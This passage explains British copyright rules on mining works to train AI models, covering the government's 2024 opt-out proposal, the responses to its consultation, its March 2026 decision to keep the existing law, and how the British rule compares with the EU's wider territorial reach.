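Britain considered adopting a rule like the European one. Its current law lets people mine works without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs licences. In December 2024 the government said it preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. Its consultation on the plan drew about 11,500 responses. Of those who responded through the online survey, 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases and 3 per cent supported the government's plan. People with a grievance are more likely to respond,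 so these figures don't measure public opinion. In a report to Parliament in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the existing law in place while it gathered more evidence.

British law therefore gives Aske a stronger right than EU law does, because a developer has to ask her before copying her work. But the British rule applies only to copying in Britain, so unless Getty wins its appeal, a company can avoid it by training abroad. The EU tries to apply its weaker right to every general-purpose model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained.
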